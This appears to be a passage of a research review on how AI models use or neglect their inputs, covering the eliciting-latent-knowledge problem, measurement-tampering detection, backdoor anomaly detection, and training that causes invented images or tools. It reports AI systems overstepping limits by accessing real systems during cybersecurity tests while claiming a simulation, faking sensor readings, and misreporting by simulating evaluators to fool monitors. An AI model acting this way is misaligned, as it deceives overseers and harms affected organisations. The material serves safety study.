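If the model's confidence is above a set threshold, software prompts it to accept the result, and otherwise to rethink. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. It works when the likely source of error is the model's own code. It would not protect against a broken code executor, because a model can write correct code, be fully confident in it, and still get back a wrong result such as 8.456.

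A model may not have enough information about a tool to catch that kind of error. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), small Qwen models sorted research papers into 40 subjects with help from a separate network that predicts subjects from the citations between papers. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the tool's answer about 98% of the time, although the tool was right for only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the group. In 83% of cases, the model called the tool only once, so it did not request the score that flags doubtful predictions.

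Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference, but deferring still improved accuracy, because the model scored only 16% to 42% without tools. Picking the best available answer for each paper would have raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 65.6%, but that requires knowing the right answers. The researchers estimated that a rule using signals such as the tool's confidence could capture between a sixth and a third of that gain.

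Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests that a model can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. The model should also treat reports from sub-agents as information to evaluate. Adjusting trust to a source's reliability agrees with the Bayesian standard for weighing evidence.

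By that standard, a logarithm of 8.456 is clear evidence of a fault, because a rough check rules it out. Search results that replace Laika with Albert II contradict a famous fact that can't have changed, so the model should at least mention the disagreement. The model has nothing to check the pharmacist's forty boxes against, but it can still truthfully say "the stock system shows forty". A pharmacist who counts fourteen will then know that the error is in the stock system.

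## When sensor readings misrepresent the world

Often nobody can directly inspect what a sensor measures, so an invalid reading may go unnoticed. The model may still have information that reveals the error, such as the fact that someone has interfered with the sensor.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when sensor readings misrepresent the world, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. Their main example is a guarded diamond.

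### The diamond and the camera

An AI system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond, which its owner can see only through a camera. The system chooses what to do as follows:

1. A network called the predictor takes the camera's recent pictures and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out that plan.
2. A second network, trained on people's judgements, scores how good the predicted pictures look.
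3. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one with the best score.

A plan that keeps thieves out and a plan that loses the diamond but feeds the camera a fake picture both produce pictures of a diamond on its pedestal, so they get the same score. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to tell the two kinds apart by reading them.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering internally, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This isn't guaranteed, since a predictor that always predicted that the camera would show a diamond would be right whether the diamond was still there or the tampering had faked it. The argument is stronger if tampering sometimes fails or affects other sensors, because the predictor then has to track the tampering to predict the readings correctly.

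### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could try to extract this information by training another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, such as simple plans and clumsy attempts at tampering. Developers would hope that a reporter trained on these cases also answers honestly about harder ones.

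Training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal model of the world into an answer. If the predictor represents what is at each position in the room, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. But training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the plan and the predicted images to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

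| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A diamond, with the photograph's edges visible | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

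Both reporters answer the first three cases correctly, so both have zero training error. They differ only in the last case, which can't help separate them because the people labelling it would write "yes".

### The first experiments

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing methods that detect measurement tampering. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they all indicate a good outcome that didn't happen. Each example includes a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome, which is withheld from the detection methods.

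In the diamond dataset, the vault is a short Python program. Some lines protect the diamond, and others are written to steal it. Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the code overwrites the shine and description checks, then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

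The 5,000 trusted examples use only simple code that never produces misleading measurements. The 20,000 untrusted examples also include harder code. In half of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there, but in one-fifth of those cases (10% of all untrusted examples) it is gone.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Most of their methods then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal states:

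- Probing for evidence of tampering compares trusted examples with untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. If two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing compares positive examples from the trusted and untrusted sets, in the hope that the fake ones look strangest.
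- Probing after concept erasure removes the information that all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted examples.

A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model. The training for the overall verdict leaves out untrusted examples that have a negative measurement, so the model has less opportunity to learn how tampering affects that verdict.

They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the third column below, AUROC instead measures how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

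| Dataset | What the measurements check | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Properties of the vault's contents | 0.93 | Four methods did much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an auditor would find that an AI had met its profit target | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has certain features | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes |
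| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the simple baselines |

A probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect on the stories, so the model's internal state contained the information. The difficulty was finding it without the right labels. Some probes trained on the trusted stories ranked fake positives above real ones. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond dataset, writing in one place that no method came close to the probe trained on true outcomes and in another that four did.

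Failed tampering leaves strong evidence in the diamond and story datasets but not in the other two, where the methods did worse. That fits the idea that the best methods rely on such evidence. But the model also predicted the measurements less accurately in those two datasets, which would make any method do worse. In all four datasets, the examples were fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to evade detection.

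### Looking for unusual processing

Later work has mostly tried a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. It records what happens inside a network when its output is known to be sound, then flags outputs that the network produces in an unusual way. For the vault, the aim would be to detect when the predictor has an unusual basis for predicting that a diamond will be visible.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned from Alice's easy questions alone, then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It scored each case by its Mahalanobis distance,

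d = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ],

where *x* is a list of readings from the model's layers, μ is their average on the easy questions and Σ describes how they normally vary. With a single reading, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were partly picking up the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. Detection then became harder on most tasks. One of the better detectors, which could also learn from unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task.

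In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) examine a model's weights instead of its internal states. They make many slightly altered versions of the model and record how well each one reproduces the original model's answers, both on trusted examples and on the new input. If the two scores rise and fall together across versions, the answers probably share a mechanism. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Some of these models were built to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal states.

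These results may not carry over to tampered measurements. An attacker who plants a backdoor adds a separate mechanism to the network, but a human simulator works the same way whether the camera is right or wrong. Checking the reporter for unusual processing would therefore not reveal the tampering. The detector would have to examine the predictor instead, and distinguish tampering from plans that are merely unfamiliar.

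### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a formal statement. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others, and arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather:

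- M stands for the measurements in a weather report, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- Y is a latent variable, one that the developers can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining.
- Q is the question and D is the AI's answer.
- E is the evaluator's judgement of the right answer.
- U is the training reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Sunshine (Y) affects the measurements (M), so an arrow runs from Y to M, and the AI may be able to infer Y. No arrow runs directly from Y to the reward (U), because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

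Measurements can also be wrong. For example, a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". If the AI learns of this, and its answers are checked against another weather station, its best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements and how windy the place usually is.

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if, given the AI's observations *o*, no other value is more probable in the AI's own model of the world, which the subscript A marks:

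P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

A football referee who relies on linesmen and repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. This definition of honesty covers only the best guess. An AI that thinks there is a 51% chance that a cold store is too warm would be honest if it answered only "too warm", although the owner would also want to know about the 49% chance that it isn't.

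Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the right answer. Their other results show how rewarding true answers can fail to produce honesty.

Suppose misleading camera footage causes the evaluator to make mistakes in five of 1,000 training cases, and the AI can predict those mistakes. An AI that knows the truth and reports it earns 995 points, while one that gives the evaluator's answer earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable AI trained on such feedback simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because an AI that can't predict them still scores highest by giving the true answer.

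The main result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. During training, rewarding true answers favours the same behaviour as rewarding answers that match the evaluator's. If the training method does not favour one AI over another when they perform equally well, it may produce an AI that aims for true answers or one that aims to match the evaluator. These AIs would behave differently only when the evaluator is wrong.

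The word "impossibility" in the title suggests a stronger result than the paper proves. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but does not estimate how often training would produce a simulator. Most of the conclusion also follows from the assumption of indifference. If direct translation were the simpler computation, and training favoured simpler computations, honesty could be the usual result. Developers might also be able to reward an AI for what happens inside the network, an approach Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

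They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the AI is right about what its instruments show. The proofs about capable AIs also require that an answer affect the reward only directly, not by changing other things the reward depends on. This condition would not hold if a vault's owner acted on the answers and the reward then depended on what happened to the diamond.

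### Would more sensors help?

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, ideally ones that watch each other, but they object to relying on this. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position.

Another proposal is to hide some sensors from the predictor and show their readings only to the people who label the training cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) objects that a human simulator could learn to predict the hidden readings too, then work out what a person would conclude from all the readings.

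People could instead investigate afterwards, perhaps with an X-ray machine built with a second AI's help. But an experiment designed by an AI could itself tamper with the evidence and make a sound vault look compromised. People could guard against this by trusting only short experiments, on the assumption that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. The Alignment Research Center gives a hypothetical counterexample in which tampering that took 10N + 100 steps can be undone, and so exposed, in N steps. Simple tampering of 200 steps takes only 10 to expose, but tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300. A limit short enough to rule out 200-step tampering would also rule out the 300-step experiment, so the most thoroughly compromised vault would pass the test.

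The Alignment Research Center also held a competition, which drew 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes and spent $274,000 in total, including smaller awards. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the pictures are the same, so one group of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn that reward without reporting what happened, by using the internal state to choose at random among the explanations that fit the pictures.

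The failures described in all these objections are possible but not necessarily likely. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so one possible failure is enough to rule a method out. Someone who has to run a vault next year might reasonably accept a method that usually works.

Roger and colleagues give a practical reason for having several measurements, even if a perfect plan could fool them all. Less perfect plans will fool only some of them, and the resulting disagreements provide examples of tampering to learn from, which a single yes-or-no reading can't. Their best method on the stories and text properties used these examples. It would have nothing to learn from if a system never failed at tampering, or if the system's training had already removed every plan that left visible traces.

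### When a statement outweighed the evidence

A prompt can misrepresent the world just as a sensor can. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. For hours, the models received tool outputs from the real internet that conflicted with the prompts.

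Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence it found indicated that the internet was real, but the model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so a false belief about a simulation doesn't explain every incident.

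Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence by showing separate copies of the model one tool output at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret them correctly, but did so less often in context. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt's statement about internet access, because the copies also didn't see the task or the model's earlier reasoning. Removing only that statement would isolate its effect better.

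The models reasonably trusted the prompt at first. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each tool return is three times as likely to come from the real internet. One return leaves the odds at 333 to 1 in favour of a simulation. But ten independent returns multiply the odds of the real internet by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes it the more likely explanation by 59 to 1. A model that weighs each return separately against the original 1,000 to 1 will dismiss all ten. A perfect replica of the internet would explain all the returns at once, but the model should give one a very low starting probability, because hardly anyone could build it.

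Poor arithmetic of this kind probably isn't the whole explanation. When Anthropic edited the record to show more clearly that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. On a new test for such reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 showed it less often than Anthropic's other production models.

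In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic initially accepted the models' own account and attributed the attacks largely to a belief that the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Under the definition Friedl and colleagues use, whether the statement "this is a simulation" was honest depends on the model's internal probabilities. Anthropic's analysis of the internal states gave only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than those states warranted.

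The same account can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. A second monitor that received the tool outputs without the model's commentary would at least not start from that conclusion.

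## Why training can leave inputs unused

Many models in the earlier sections had the input they needed but still answered from memory, while others described inputs they had never received. Training explains part of this, because it usually rewards a right answer however the model reached it. If a model can answer a question about a picture from the wording alone, it earns the same reward as a model that uses the picture.

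### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Training on questions about images usually minimises the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the lowest loss a model can reach with the image and the lowest it can reach without. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, they prove that

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = I(A; V | Q).

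The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When it is small, a model that ignores every image can reach nearly the lowest possible loss.

The proof assumes that the models can represent any set of probabilities and that the loss is an average over all possible examples, not a finite training set. It shows that the loss doesn't rule out a model that ignores images, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that training tends to produce such a model because the language model has already been pretrained on text for a long time.

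Suppose a dataset has yes-or-no questions about X-rays. The usual answer to each question is right 90% of the time, and the X-ray always settles the matter. With base-2 logarithms, a model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. A model that never looks at the X-ray but gives the usual answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of

0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

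A perfect reader of X-rays has a loss of zero. The model can therefore make the first 0.53 bits of improvement without the image, and only the remaining 0.47 bits reward it for using the image. Most of those 0.47 bits come from the one question in ten with an unusual answer. If the X-rays were so unclear that even the best reader could be only 95% sure, the reward for using them would shrink to about 0.18 bits.

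Still, 0.47 bits is a substantial incentive to use the image. A model that ignores images is nearly optimal only when the answers are even more predictable from the questions. At 99% predictability, the incentive is at most 0.08 bits.

Real datasets vary widely in how much their questions depend on images. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model was right on 46% of them. They say this comes close to the condition in their proof, but guessing accounts for much of it. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but if all five had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 70%. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, the figure was 17.5%. The images helped most with questions about scanned documents, so a model that ignored them there would have a high loss. The argument applies much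 better to the medical exam questions, where images added almost nothing.

### Inputs that training never shows

The second proposition concerns absent and mismatched images. In ordinary training data, every image is present and belongs to its question, so what a model does with a blank or unrelated image has no effect on the loss. Two models that agree on the training examples have equal losses, even if one responds to a blank image by saying that no photograph arrived and the other describes an imaginary mole.

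That much follows almost from the definition of the loss. To predict what the model will say, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption: without an image, the model averages its answers over the images it would expect with such a question. If it mostly expects one kind of image, *v\**, then

P(a | q, no image) ≈ P(a | q, v\*).

The model then answers as if it had received the most likely image. This would explain why models often invent diseases, since people tend to photograph moles that worry them. But the assumption is only a hypothesis about what happens inside the network.

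The second proposition holds no matter how informative the images are. A model could read every valid image correctly and still invent the contents of a missing one, because nothing in its training discouraged this.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues addressed both problems with extra training in two stages:

1. The first stage adjusts the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. It brings the vector for each question closer to the vector for its own image than to those for four wrong ones.
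2. The second stage shows the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three.

They prove that if the images carry some information, adding a suitable contrast between right and wrong images to the loss ensures that every model that ignores the images does worse than the best model. But the first stage uses a simpler contrast that the proof doesn't cover. When they trained with the contrast covered by the proof, the rate of mirages (confident answers without valid visual evidence) stayed near its original level. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

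The second stage of training causes most of the change in how often the model produces a mirage. The table's three middle columns show how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so after second-stage training on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
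| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone raised accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also made the model answer almost every question about a bad image. This result is the best evidence for the second proposition. Adding blank images to the training data taught the model to decline only questions about blank images, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't teach it to refuse questions about bad images.

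However, the training also makes the model decline some valid images. Over four runs of the full training that differed only in their random seed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of them. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can reduce refusals after training by lowering the score of the word that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut refusals of valid images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

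The training still worked on unfamiliar material. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten subject areas out of the second stage and tested on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered every area. On MMStar, a separate question set, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. The bad images in the MMStar test were again blank or mismatched, so other faults, such as a half-loaded picture, remain untested. Accuracy on valid images changed little in most runs, which suggests that the models learned more about when to decline than about how to read images.

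### The same problem with documents

The first proof doesn't require V to be an image, so it also applies to a document that adds little to what a model already knows. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) makes a similar argument about instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests. Many of the examples rely little on the text the user supplies, and a model that learned the answers in pretraining doesn't need that text. The paper's remedy is to mark the training examples that depend on the text, so that the same mark can later prompt the model to use the text.

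However, relying less on the context after instruction tuning can be reasonable. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models in three families were less likely than their base versions to accept a short false statement in the prompt. The paper interprets this as justified doubt about an unsupported claim.

Training a model to rely more on the context can make it worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model's answers became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions dropped by 37.9%. Shorter answers don't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell among answers of similar length.

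Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found that training a model with more relevant documents can weaken its recall. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, varying how many of the eight documents given with each question were on its subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

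The explanation is similar to the argument about images. If the answer is in the context, the model has less need to store it in its weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a longer context never increases the minimum information the weights need to reach a given loss. Their proof doesn't show that training reaches this minimum, but they also found that relevant documents shifted training updates from feed-forward networks, which seem to store facts, to attention, which copies from the context.

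### Reasoning training and invented tools

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Reasoning Trap* whether training models this way to improve their reasoning also makes them invent tools. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that only that tool could answer, then withheld it. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should have replied that it lacked the tool it needed.

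The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented or misused a tool instead, and its average reward on ordinary tool tasks.

| Training | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Rewarded for calling tools without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Rewarded for reasoning, then calling tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, then taught to prefer honest refusals | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

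Yin and colleagues found that training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also made the model invent tools more often, so overfitting to tool use can't be the whole explanation. A general decline in following instructions is also an unlikely cause, because the model trained to reason before calling tools lost only 1.4 and 2.6 points on two tests of instruction-following and improved on an independent test of tool use.

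They conclude that reasoning itself is most closely associated with the increase. However, the comparison in the table does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning. The two trained models had the same data and rewards, but the one that reasoned learned the tool tasks much better, so training may also have changed it more. In the second test, the prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

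Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because a user can switch their reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With no tools available, switching it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool, the smaller model's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, and the larger model's from 46.6% to 50.7%. Three of the four increases were under 5 points, and the largest was about 21, whereas training added 55 points in the no-tools test.

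Reasoning can also help, as it did when Kaynar and colleagues tested agents after tool failures. But training that rewards completed tasks may teach a model to act even when it should stop.

The last row of the table shows the effect of preference training on pairs of responses in which the better one said that a tool was missing or, when the tool was available, used it correctly. This reversed much of the increase in invented tools, but they remained more common than before any training, and the model lost almost half of its gains on tool tasks. An instruction to use only the listed tools lowered the no-tools rate by less than three points. All of these tests involve single tool calls, so the effect on longer tasks is unknown.

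### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Search agents rewarded only for correct answers can also neglect what they retrieve. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1, one of the agents whose citations moved when researchers planted matching words. On questions that require several facts, a judging model rated Search-R1's reasoning after a search as faithful to the retrieved text in only 56.4% of cases. A version with an added reward for correct formatting scored 23.6%, because it often searched again without discussing the results.

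Zhou and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = correct answer + 0.05 · (the reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 · (the answer appears in the reasoning).

Judging every step with a large model would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a smaller one to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. The smaller model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 cases. The researchers phased in the new rewards after the first pass through the training data, because an agent that received them from the start became more faithful but less accurate.

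The best version kept only the reward for using the retrieved text. Across seven sets of questions, its average faithfulness on this measure rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Faithfulness rose by about 14 points on the two sets that resembled the training questions and about half as much, 7 points, on the other five. Accuracy rose more on those five sets, by 2.0 points compared with 0.6 on the two similar ones.

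The same small judge supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to write what this judge accepts. The scores also don't show whether different retrieved text would have changed the answer, because they measure only whether the written reasoning agrees with the text that was retrieved.

### Keeping only questions that need the video

A more direct way to make a model use an input is to remove the training examples that don't require it. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini 263,071 questions about videos and images without the videos or images, discarded the 30.9% the model answered correctly, and used the rest to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning.

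The table shows average accuracy on three separate tests of video understanding. The last column covers only questions that GPT-5 mini couldn't answer without the video.

| Model, with 64 frames per video | All questions | Questions that need the video |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Trained on all the data | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| Trained on the selected questions | 59.5% | 47.9% |

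Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 6.2-point gap between the two trained models, but the selection alone may not explain it. The model trained on all the data is Video-R1, an earlier system whose training also included a supervised stage on written reasoning. A model with only supervised training also scored below the original model. The 2.3-point gain over the original model is a safer estimate of what the new training achieved. Comparison with a model trained on a random 69% of the questions would show how much of that gain came from the selection.

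The gain carried over to tests outside the training data, and accuracy rose slightly on two image tests. The selected data also helped the model use more frames, and its average rose from 56.8% at 16 frames to 59.5% at 64.

Like B-Clean, this filter removes questions that a model got right by guessing. GPT-5 answered 48.2% of the questions in one of the video tests correctly without the video. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 31% of the answers.

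The filter can also create a new shortcut. In the X-ray example, a text-only model that always gave the usual answer would be right on 90% of the questions, and the filter would discard those questions. Every remaining question would have the unusual answer, so a model could score perfectly by always choosing it, without looking at an X-ray. The risk is lower for questions with many possible answers. Pairing each question with two images that have different answers would avoid it.

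### Learning from answers written without the context

A model can also learn from examples of its own failures to use a document. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) produced such examples by switching off retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the context. Switching off 100 of these heads in a small Llama 2 model reduced the share of statements supported by the documents from 80.1% to 35.6%, while switching off other heads at random had no significant effect. The errors caused by switching off retrieval heads were similar in kind to the model's ordinary errors, mostly incomplete or invented details.

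In one example, a document gives the storage capacity of Lake Kariba as 185 cubic kilometres, and the model with its heads switched off wrote 180. Huang and colleagues trained models on faithful answers that followed one marker and unfaithful answers that followed another. When the trained model answers a question, the software runs it with each marker and combines the scores for every possible next token:

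combined score = 1.2 · (score after the faithful marker) − 0.2 · (score after the unfaithful marker)

Suppose "185", the correct number, scores 4.0 after the faithful marker and 2.0 after the unfaithful one, while "180" scores 3.5 and 5.0. The combined scores are 4.4 for "185" and 3.2 for "180", so the correct number's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.2.

Average support over five sets of questions rose from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 80.0% with the unfaithful examples, and to 82.4% with the combined scores. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 82.3%. Replacing names in correct answers, a simpler way to make bad examples, raised average support only to 73.4%.

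Some answers became less useful. On questions from a forum for simple explanations, the answers covered 42.1% of the expected points, down from 47.9%. On two of the other four sets, the wording also moved further from the reference answers. Human raters, however, gave a larger version of the model 3.8 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.2 for its ordinarily fine-tuned counterpart and 4.2 for GPT-4o.

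The five test sets were separate from the training data, but all supplied documents that contained the answer. The results therefore don't show how the model responds to missing or false information. Stronger copying might make it more likely to repeat a false document, as happened with the models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained with relevant documents.
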